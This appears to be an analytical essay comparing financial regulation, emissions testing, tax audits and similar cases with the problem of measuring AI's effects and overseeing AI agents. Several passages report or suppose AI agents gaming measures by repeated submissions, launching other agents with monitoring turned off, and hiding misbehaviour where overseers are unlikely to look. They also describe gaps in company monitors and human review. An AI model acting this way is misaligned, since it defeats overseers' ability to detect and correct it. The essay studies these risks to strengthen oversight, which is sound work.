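Secrecy also stops banks from finding errors in the models and from predicting the capital requirements they must plan for. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024. One party, quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, blamed flawed and secret models for unnecessary swings in capital requirements. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models every year and to invite comments on material changes and on each year's scenarios. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that these changes would help banks to plan and to lend. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board, opposed the proposals, warning that they would make the test easier for banks to game.

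The Fed asked for comments by 22 January 2026 and then extended the deadline. It published the model documentation for the 2026 test with the proposal, without waiting for a final rule. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025) show that it later added coefficients missing from the models of bank revenue. The Fed would therefore have to build new models to return to secrecy.

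The Fed says capital ratios at the banks it tests have more than doubled since 2009, and it credits both the stress tests and stricter capital rules. Without a comparison group of similar banks that weren't tested, nobody can say how much the tests or their secrecy contributed.

Secrecy also protects a measure less well when whatever is being tested can make many attempts. A bank gets one official result a year, from which it can infer little about the Fed's equations. An AI agent that can submit thousands of slightly different answers and see each score can find answers that score well without the formula. A regulator testing AI systems with a secret measure would also have to limit how often anyone could consult it.

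### Minutes to crash, years to record

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed in what became known as the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by almost 9% within minutes, and some securities traded for pennies (Hawke, 2024, *Can SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Survive Post-Chevron?*). Prices recovered most of their losses within the hour.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, had no single record of what had happened. Crenshaw (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recounts that over the next ten days the agency gathered and analysed data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on every exchange in every millisecond. On 30 September, almost five months after the crash, the SEC and the futures markets regulator published a joint explanation that centred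 on a large automated sale of futures. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

To be quicker next time, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order and trade in US shares and options. Its history shows how slowly an institution can build an instrument even when it has legal powers and a clear reason to hurry. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* dates the proposal to 26 May 2010. IFLR's *PRIMER* dates the rule to July 2012, the approval of the detailed plan to November 2016 and the first reports from brokers to June 2020. SIFMA's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)* treats the transaction database as fully operational from December 2021. Sherwood News' *The SEC's state-of-the-art market monitoring system is fully operational* gives 31 May 2024, the deadline for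 full compliance by brokers, and mentions long disputes over who would pay. By the later date, the database had taken 14 years to complete. It still faced pressure from politicians and exchanges to cut it back, according to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*.

Regulators acted without waiting for the record of the crash, although the delay in producing it looks like strong evidence that measurement cannot keep up with machines. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC slowed the market because it could not make its records much faster. Regulators did not need to know what had caused the crash to see that a pause would give people time to look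 at what was happening.

A pause works in share trading because all the trades go through a small number of exchanges. The decisions that hospitals, lenders and ministries make with AI don't go through any similar central system. The closest equivalent is probably the release of new models, since a few developers supply a large share of the AI that organisations use. A government able to stagger a release could delay some of its effects, but it could not cancel decisions people had already made with the model.

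### When banks supply the risk estimates

Basel I, the set of rules that international regulators agreed on in the 1980s, sorted bank loans into a few broad categories, each with a flat capital requirement. A bank could take more risk without holding more capital by choosing the riskiest loans in a category. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let large banks calculate requirements with their own models instead. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant it had to hold less capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, but some banks had more than a hundred, with thousands of parameters.

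*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks estimated default risk honestly, using the German central bank's records of individual loans. Supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under the standard rules. The bank estimated a default probability for both groups, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for loans under its own models. Many firms also borrowed from two banks, with one loan under each system. Both banks were then estimating the same firm's chance of defaulting within the year, but only the bank whose loan was under its own model gained from a low estimate.

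For the same firm in the same year, banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined capital requirements, which cut the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates fell even further below actual default rates. Using the actual rates would have raised required capital for the loans under banks' own models by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The recession could explain some of that shortfall, since a bank may honestly fail to foresee a downturn. It could less easily explain the difference between banks' estimates, because both banks faced the same economy and the same borrower.

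Other results also point to incentives. Banks' risk estimates were lowest where they gained most from a low estimate, for instance when they were short of capital. Banks charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier than they had reported. Most of the distortion came from loans issued after the reform rather than existing loans moved to the new system, as if the models had become worse at predicting risk once low estimates were worth money. The large banks that used their own models expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

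Regulators responded in 2017 by adding an output floor to the next set of rules, Basel III. It limits how much a bank can save by using its own models:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 72.5% of the standard figure

Suppose the standard figure is 100. A bank whose honest figure is 90 but which reports 65 must now use 72.5, so the floor recovers 7.5 of the 25 points the bank hid. If the bank reports 75 instead, the floor has no effect. A bank whose honest figure is 60 must also use 72.5, so the rule treats careful and dishonest banks alike and gives both a reason to hold riskier loans. The floor limits the damage from banks' unreliable figures by using them less, but it relies on a cruder measure that banks learned to exploit decades ago.

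The same trade-off would arise if AI developers measured the effects of their own systems. A government could cap how favourable a developer's figures may be, but it would first need its own rough measure of those effects.

### A benchmark made of opinions

Until recently, lenders around the world used LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, to set interest rates, and it appeared in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks, rather than reporting the rates on actual loans. For a panel of 16, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the rest.

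This averaging made manipulation harder but didn't prevent it. If the 16 answers run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01 percentage points, the average of the middle eight is 3.075%. If the bank that would have answered 3.11% says 3.00% instead, the administrator discards its answer, but the 3.03% answer moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 3.065%. That saves $250,000 for a trader whose bank pays the rate on $10 billion for three months.

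Traders asked colleagues to submit convenient figures, often in messages that investigators later read. During the crisis, some banks also reported rates that were too low because each bank's answer was public, and a high one suggested that other banks did not trust it. Newspapers raised doubts in 2008. Barclays admitted misconduct in June 2012 and agreed to pay about $450 million to British and US authorities, and other banks later paid billions more.

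Britain made submitting a LIBOR rate a regulated activity in 2013, but banks were making so few of the underlying loans that even an honest bank often had to guess its rate. Regulators therefore moved contracts to rates calculated from transactions. The main replacement in dollars, SOFR, is based on more than a trillion dollars a day of overnight loans secured by US government debt. To move SOFR, a bank would have to make real loans at a bad price, in large amounts. The last panel of banks for dollar LIBOR stopped submitting rates in June 2023.

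SOFR is harder to manipulate partly because it measures something different from LIBOR. LIBOR included the risk that a bank might fail, while SOFR is based on secured loans and includes almost none of that risk. To avoid a sudden change in the rates on existing contracts, the industry added a fixed amount to SOFR. For the three-month rate this was 0.26 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over five years. The correction required a long period in which both rates existed, and it could not restore the lost information about banks' health.

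Relying on records of what people did instead of their opinions could also help with AI wherever influence leaves a record, such as who approved a loan. But nobody trades influence over a ministry every day at a visible price, as lenders do with money.

### Danielsson's case against risk models

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has long argued that risk models can fail even when every bank reports honestly. In 2002 he proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." Banks may all react to the model's output in the same way, which changes the risk it was meant to estimate.

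A common measure of risk, value at risk, is the loss that a model predicts a bank will exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank holds $1 billion of shares, and daily changes in their value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, its value at risk is about $23 million. Suppose the bank's limit is also $23 million. If the standard deviation doubles to 2%, so does the value at risk, and the bank has to sell half its shares. One bank can do this without moving the market, but if many banks use similar models and limits, they sell together, prices fall, measured risk rises again, and they have to sell more. Data from calm years don't show this effect, because no bank was forced to sell.

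Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin compared such markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and because they all felt the same movement, they adjusted at the same time and made the swaying worse. An engineer who assumed that people walk independently would have calculated almost no risk of this.

Danielsson's corollary is too strong if it means that regulators can learn nothing from such a model. As with companies that copy a published statistic, the size of the response matters. In a market where each 1% fall in prices triggers sales that lower them by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2% and stops. If the sales lower prices by 0.9% instead, the same initial fall grows to 10%. But regulators may be unable to distinguish the two markets using past data.

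Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. They argue that crises are too rare and too different from one another for machine learning to learn much from them, and that the authorities' objectives can change during a crisis. Danielsson has estimated that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis about once in 43 years. At that rate, the 38 OECD members would together have almost one a year, but crises like the one in 2008 hit many countries at once, so there are far fewer independent examples.

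They propose judging each use of AI by whether there are enough data, whether the rules stay fixed, whether the objective is clear, who has authority to decide, who is responsible, and how bad a mistake could be. Routine checks on banks' reports do well on most of these criteria, while crisis management does badly. They still expect AI to spread unnoticed into higher-level decisions because it is cheap and performs well. In later work they warn that AI could make a crisis unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks. They recommend that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of banks, and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically.

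These are forecasts, not findings from a crisis that AI caused, though the Flash Crash showed that even simpler programs could act faster than their supervisors could respond. The proposed remedy would also make the supervisor's measurements less independent. If a supervisor and the banks it watches rely on models from the same developer, they may overlook the same danger, and the supervisor's system would become another participant in the market it is meant to measure.

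### How closely do financial authorities watch AI?

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that financial authorities' efforts to monitor AI were "still at an early stage". Finance ought to be one of the easiest places to monitor AI, because the authorities know which firms to ask and can require answers. The Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how financial firms use AI, but most did so irregularly, participation was usually voluntary, and definitions of AI differed so much that figures from two countries might not be comparable. Only a little over a third of the authorities with supervisory powers had any formal reporting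 on AI.

Respondents knew least about the danger that worries Danielsson, that AI could lead firms to trade in the same direction. Many asked firms about their outside suppliers of AI or how they managed their models. Only a few collected data on whether firms' trades were converging because of AI, which no single firm could report because each sees only its own trades. The Financial Stability Board suggests indicators that authorities could use but acknowledges that they are hard to match to particular vulnerabilities.

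The slow start may partly reflect low urgency. Financial firms still appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions in 2025, and several authorities were waiting to see whether they needed new reporting rules. Waiting keeps costs down, but if critical use then spreads quickly, authorities will start collecting baseline data late.

### How far does the analogy reach?

The financial cases refute the strongest form of the argument about AI, which holds that any one of three conditions makes measurement impossible. Banks responded to being measured, markets changed faster than the records, and firms ran the measuring instruments themselves. Regulators still learned a great deal, and Behn and colleagues could even estimate the size of the distortion.

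The repairs depended on regulators' legal powers over banks. A bank needs a licence, and a regulator can withdraw it, demand records of individual loans and impose fines. By contrast, most companies need no licence to use AI, and some of the best evidence about AI comes from developers that decide what outsiders may see or publish. Governments could create similar powers over AI by law, as they did in finance, so the lack of them reflects political choices more than any property of AI. But the Financial Stability Board's survey suggests that such powers are not enough if authorities make little use of them.

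Regulators also had more time. British banks and companies found ways around the controls over months and years, and the distortion in German banks' estimates built up loan by loan. AI may spread through the economy no faster than this, but an agent already in use could learn to exploit a measure within days, and the problem might appear at once in every organisation that uses the same model.

Regulators made most of their fixes only after something had visibly gone wrong. In each case, a quick, crude fix came well before a better one.

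| Case | Problem became visible | Early repair | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| £M3 targets | 1980 | Officials override the target, 1980 | Inflation target, 1992 |
| Flash Crash | 2010 | Trading pauses, 2010 | Audit trail complete, 2024 |
| LIBOR | 2008 | Submissions regulated, 2013 | Last dollar panel ends, 2023 |
| Banks' own risk models | 2008 | Minimum capital regardless of risk weights, agreed 2010 | Output floor agreed 2017, in full effect in the EU in 2030 |

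The four later repairs took between 12 and 22 years, while the early ones took five years at most. If AI reduced people's influence as quickly as in the fast trend discussed earlier, which does serious harm after ten years, only the early repairs would have come in time. The early repairs also required less knowledge. Officials in 1980 could cut interest rates without knowing why £M3 was growing, and the SEC could introduce trading pauses before it understood the crash.

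But even a crude repair requires a visible problem, and finance has many: markets crash, banks fail, and shoppers notice inflation. Gradual disempowerment might include no equivalent event that convinces everyone the measures have failed. The study of German banks offers some hope, because it found the distortion by comparing estimates for the same borrower, without waiting for a bank to collapse. That comparison was possible because the central bank already had records of the loans.

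Financial failures were also recoverable, though they often did great harm. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and took six years to fall back to 5%, where it had been when the recession began. Governments could rescue banks and rewrite the rules because they still had the authority and expertise to do so, and voters could punish governments that did it badly. An early failure to measure AI's effects, such as an adoption survey that misses half the users, would be just as recoverable. A failure that went unnoticed until people could no longer run their institutions without AI might not be recoverable, because repairing it would require the influence they had lost.

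Financial regulators also stand outside the banks they supervise, at least in principle. A government that measured how much influence its citizens keep over the state would be measuring itself, possibly with the same AI systems it uses to govern. Britain's £M3 target shows the risk, because the government set it for its own policy and was among those that manipulated the figure.

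## Which measurements hold up when their object adapts?

Financial regulators mostly repaired their measures after banks and traders found ways around them. Researchers studying AI can plan for this from the start. They can measure behaviour in ordinary use instead of in a test, check what organisations report against records that others keep, look for physical traces that are hard to fake, or plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Researchers in other fields have tried all four methods on subjects that had good reason to mislead them.

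### Measuring cars on the road

In the early 2010s, regulators tested the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. The emission controls worked properly in the laboratory but not on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to asthma and early deaths.

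The International Council on Clean Transportation hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes how the engineers drove diesel cars around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In 2015 the US government accused Volkswagen of using illegal software in about half a million cars.

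Europe responded by adding a road test. The law already limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory. According to DieselNet's *EU*, from September 2017 new models could emit at most 2.1 times that limit on the road, or 168 milligrams. Regulators later cut this factor to 1.43 and then to 1.10, partly because portable instruments had become more accurate. Roadside measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023 suggest that the road test worked. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that NOx from new diesel cars fell almost to the level of petrol cars, after rising for years while the laboratory limits got stricter.

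Those earlier increases involved every manufacturer. Most cars did not need software to detect a test, because engineers had tuned them for laboratory conditions and paid less attention to others. Language models tuned to a benchmark can have the same problem.

A road test also limits how steep, fast and cold a valid trip may be, so manufacturers can tune cars for those conditions instead. Concawe, an oil industry research body, notes that cars that pass may still struggle in very fast driving, heavy congestion or cold weather. ICCT reports that some diesel cars certified to the strictest standards still emit 2 to 4 times the limit.

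For AI, the equivalent is to study ordinary work. If a clinic's AI agent logs waiting times, researchers could themselves time the waits for a random sample of appointments. Inside AI companies, automated monitors already read much of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, points out gaps in this coverage. OpenAI monitors its models in "most" settings, and its agents have launched other agents with monitoring turned off. Unlike a Volkswagen, which could not choose roads without instruments, an agent may be able to choose to work where it is not monitored. Outsiders also can read an AI company's logs only if the company agrees or the law requires it, whereas the engineers in California needed no permission from Volkswagen.

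### Records that someone else keeps

Tax authorities have long had to measure people who gain from a false answer. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, a random half of whom were thoroughly audited. Third parties such as employers, banks and pension funds also report about 95% of income to the tax authority. Taxpayers understated this income by well under 1%, but they left out roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Overall evasion was therefore only about 2%.

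The audits also changed behaviour. The following year, audited people declared more self-reported income, while their declared income from sources that third parties also reported hardly changed. An audited group is therefore no longer representative, so researchers have to draw a new sample each time.

An employer's wage record is useful because the employer wants to deduct the full wage from its profits, even though the worker would pay less tax if the wage looked smaller. AI suppliers' invoices have a similar advantage. A firm may exaggerate its use of AI to investors and play it down in a layoff notice, but it wants to deduct what it paid, and the supplier has to declare the income. A statistical office with access to suppliers' sales records could compare them with firms' survey answers.

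Random audits can reveal some of what invoices do not show. Suppose 10,000 firms report whether AI makes their hiring decisions, and auditors check a random 400. If 20% of the checked reports are false, the share among all 10,000 is probably between 16% and 24%. Firms cannot avoid the audit even if they know exactly how it works, because they do not know which firms the auditors will pick.

Catching errors takes many more audits than estimating how many there are. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to audit a stream of AI decisions when the errors may adapt to past audits. It aims to keep the following ratio below a chosen level:

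share of errors that escape = expected unaudited errors ÷ expected total errors

An auditor who picks decisions at random has to check 90% of them to let only 10% of errors through. The auditor can try to reduce this work by using a clue, such as the AI's stated confidence, to choose which decisions to check. A researcher who only wants to estimate how common errors are can check a random 4% of decisions and multiply the number of errors found by 25.

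Audits and third-party records work less well when there is no clear fact to check. An auditor can establish that a firm paid for an AI system more easily than whether the manager who signed a plan actually decided anything. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no supplier's invoice for AI, much as a cash payment leaves no bank record. If a supplier and its customer both gain from exaggerating what AI does, their accounts may agree and still be wrong.

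### Traces that are hard to fake

Governments can't easily manipulate satellite records of light at night, so these records can help check whether they exaggerate economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared the two and found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The difference was larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that reports 2.7% growth probably grew by about 2%.

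Martinez told UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, that the extra growth was concentrated in government spending and public investment. Trade figures were not inflated in this way, presumably because a country's trading partners keep records too.

The estimate uses democracies as a baseline, but they may overstate their growth too. Chan and co-authors also used night-time lights and found that over-reported growth in democracies tends to come before a rise in support for the government. If democracies do exaggerate, the 35% is only the gap between them and autocracies, and the total overstatement by autocracies is larger.

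AI leaves traces in electricity use, chip purchases and payments. A government could use these to check a company that claims to have slowed its AI development, or a country that reports implausibly little. But it would need a stable relationship between the trace and the activity, and improvements in hardware and software keep changing that relationship. If the amount of AI work done per unit of electricity doubled each year, electricity use could stay flat for three years while AI work grew eightfold. Payments have a similar weakness, because a price cut can lower spending while use grows.

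Like adoption figures, these traces don't show who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced text that would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read. The electricity bill would have been the same whether people or agents had chosen the problem.

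Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring control more directly, by how much computing power agents may use for experiments without human approval. Suppose agents use 80% of a company's computing power but can allocate only 5% without approval. If that 5% grew to 50%, authority would have moved to the agents even if total electricity use stayed the same. But this figure comes from the company's own permission records, so it lacks the independence that makes physical traces attractive.

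### Planting errors for people to catch

Planted errors can help to tell whether a low override rate reflects good advice or inattentive staff. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending people examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. The tester knows that these cases are wrong, so the share that staff catch shows directly how well they are checking. If staff catch real errors as often as planted ones and never reject good advice, then

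real errors ≈ real recommendations overridden ÷ share of planted errors caught

The two offices described earlier each overrode 20 of 1,000 recommendations. Suppose a tester now adds 100 flawed recommendations to each office's work.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Estimated real errors | 20 | 200 |
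| Estimated real errors missed | 0 | 180 |

Office B caught 10 of 100 planted errors, so its true catch rate could be from about 5.5% to 17.5%, which would mean about 115 to 365 real errors. Even Office A could be missing up to 3% of errors. If staff also reject good advice, the tester has to check a sample of their rejections too.

Airports and medical laboratories already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays of real luggage, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. According to press reports in 2015, undercover investigators running covert tests got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

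Planted cases can also change how people work. Real weapons are so rare that screeners become less inclined to suspect one, and the planted images help keep them alert. The measured catch rate therefore applies to screeners who expect tests, and they may catch fewer weapons if the tests stop.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a backdoor in a code change, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If people picked those 50 at random, a flagged flaw would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. In practice, other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, which should improve the odds, but Anthropic has not tested those steps or the human review extensively. Apollo has tested AI monitors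 at Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November 2026 nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

A catch rate also depends on how much checking people have time for. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed financial drafts, some containing one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. This is a reason to run planted-error tests under a normal workload, although it is not direct evidence about people. An office tested on a quiet afternoon could do well and still miss most errors during a busy week.

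Researchers can adapt the method to decisions that have no right answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. In mock council meetings, an assistant could argue for a new library in a random half of the meetings and for a swimming pool in the rest. If councillors chose the library in 70% of the meetings where the assistant favoured it and in 40% of the others, its advice changed about 30 decisions in 100. Researchers could not do this in a real council without manipulating what gets built.

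### When people notice a fault but don't act

A comment on the forum post points out that planted errors tend to test for failures people already expect. They also miss institutions that notice a fault but respond too slowly, or do nothing because they fear legal liability. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the agent's run. A test that measured only whether anyone noticed the problem would have counted this as a success.

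Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately how long they take to fix a problem. That figure could also show when reviewers are overwhelmed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency. Testers could plant a flaw and track it until someone fixes it, but they would have to step in before it did any harm. They could hardly use this method to learn whether a company would withdraw a profitable product.

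*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its misbehaviour to those areas. Staff might then keep catching planted errors while missing more and more real ones. Testers can reduce this risk by basing new planted errors on failures found in random audits, but they will always be somewhat behind the agent.

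### Who is allowed to look?

Anyone can measure a car on a public road or buy satellite images, but Danish tax inspectors needed legal powers, and testers can't plant errors in an organisation's work without its cooperation. The organisations that volunteer are probably not typical, since those with poor oversight have the most to lose by taking part. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies voluntarily disclose what they have delegated to agents, but do so irregularly and each with its own metrics. They recommend a common standard set by the US government, with independent checks and confidential reports to the authorities.

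The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI in high-risk areas such as hiring and credit scoring, which may give regulators a legal basis for measuring that oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. Regulators could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether staff know that people tend to trust AI too much. Or they could test whether staff notice and correct errors. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it without overseeing anything. Tests are more convincing, but they require expertise, may need repeating when the staff or the AI system changes, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. Regulators could limit the cost by using checklists everywhere and testing a random sample.

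Tests of human oversight are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge individual workers. They suggest that a missed error could instead lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Regulators could ask for results by team rather than by worker, although this offers little protection in very small teams. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding an AI system should not harm a worker's career, since staff may otherwise let through errors they have noticed.

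The designs differ in how much they intrude on privacy. Third-party records cover nearly everyone but can be limited to a few facts, such as the amount on an invoice. An audit collects much more detail about a few cases, and in the hiring example 9,600 of the 10,000 firms would not have to hand over anything. Reading ordinary conversations with an AI system is the most intrusive option, because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships. Invoices and audits would be enough to answer many questions about firms.

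### Will AI improve measurement as fast as it complicates it?

AI could make all of this cheaper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. This is more encouraging than the finding that nine AI judges are worth about two independent ones. Those judges voted, so the majority could outvote a correct judge, but when researchers pool lists of errors, only one system has to notice an error for it to be caught.

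Pooling also combines the false alarms, which Litvak did not count. If ten systems each raised 20 different false alarms per paper, someone would have to check all 200. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had removed information from a paper. That weakness is worrying for studies of AI agenda control, because an AI can control an agenda partly by leaving options out.

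The optimistic view is most convincing where a shortage of labour limits measurement. If AI allowed auditors to check 4,000 of the 10,000 firms instead of 400, the margin of error would shrink from about 4 points to about 1. But firms can use the same technology to produce more convincing paperwork, and auditors using AI would still need access to the records and a definition of what counts as a human decision. The claim that AI will improve measurement as fast as it complicates it is a guess, because nobody has compared the two rates.

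### Do indicators need regular replacement?

Another view is that officials should regularly replace any indicator used for control, because it will eventually stop working. But each replacement interrupts the series. Suppose an agency replaces an indicator every year and links each new version to the old one with an independent error of 1 percentage point. After ten years, the nine links would add a typical error of 3 points, so the agency could not be confident that a total change of 5 points was real. If it had replaced the indicator only once, the typical error from linking would be 1 point, and it could be confident that the change was real.

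Linking a new indicator to an old one can also preserve the distortion that the agency wanted to remove. If companies have raised the old indicator by 5 points through gaming, and the agency adjusts the new indicator to match, the new series will include those 5 points. To avoid this, the agency needs separate evidence, such as from random audits, of how much of the gap between the two indicators is due to gaming.

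Officials can often change a test but keep measuring the same quantity. Europe introduced its on-road emissions test in four stages between 2016 and 2018 and revised it again in 2022, but the test still measured NOx per kilometre, and roadside sensors provided a continuous record. Officials can also run two measures side by side. The United States updates its main national school assessment as teaching changes, but also runs a separate one that has stayed much more stable since the 1970s to keep results comparable over time.

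A regulator could do something similar with planted errors, replacing most of them every year but reusing a secret tenth to compare one year with the next. If staff began to catch a much higher share of the old errors than of new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones had probably leaked, and the regulator would need to retire them.

Random audits need replacing less often than other indicators, because knowing the rules does not help anyone avoid being audited. It is therefore probably better to check each indicator regularly against a small random audit, and replace it when the two begin to diverge, than to replace indicators on a fixed schedule.
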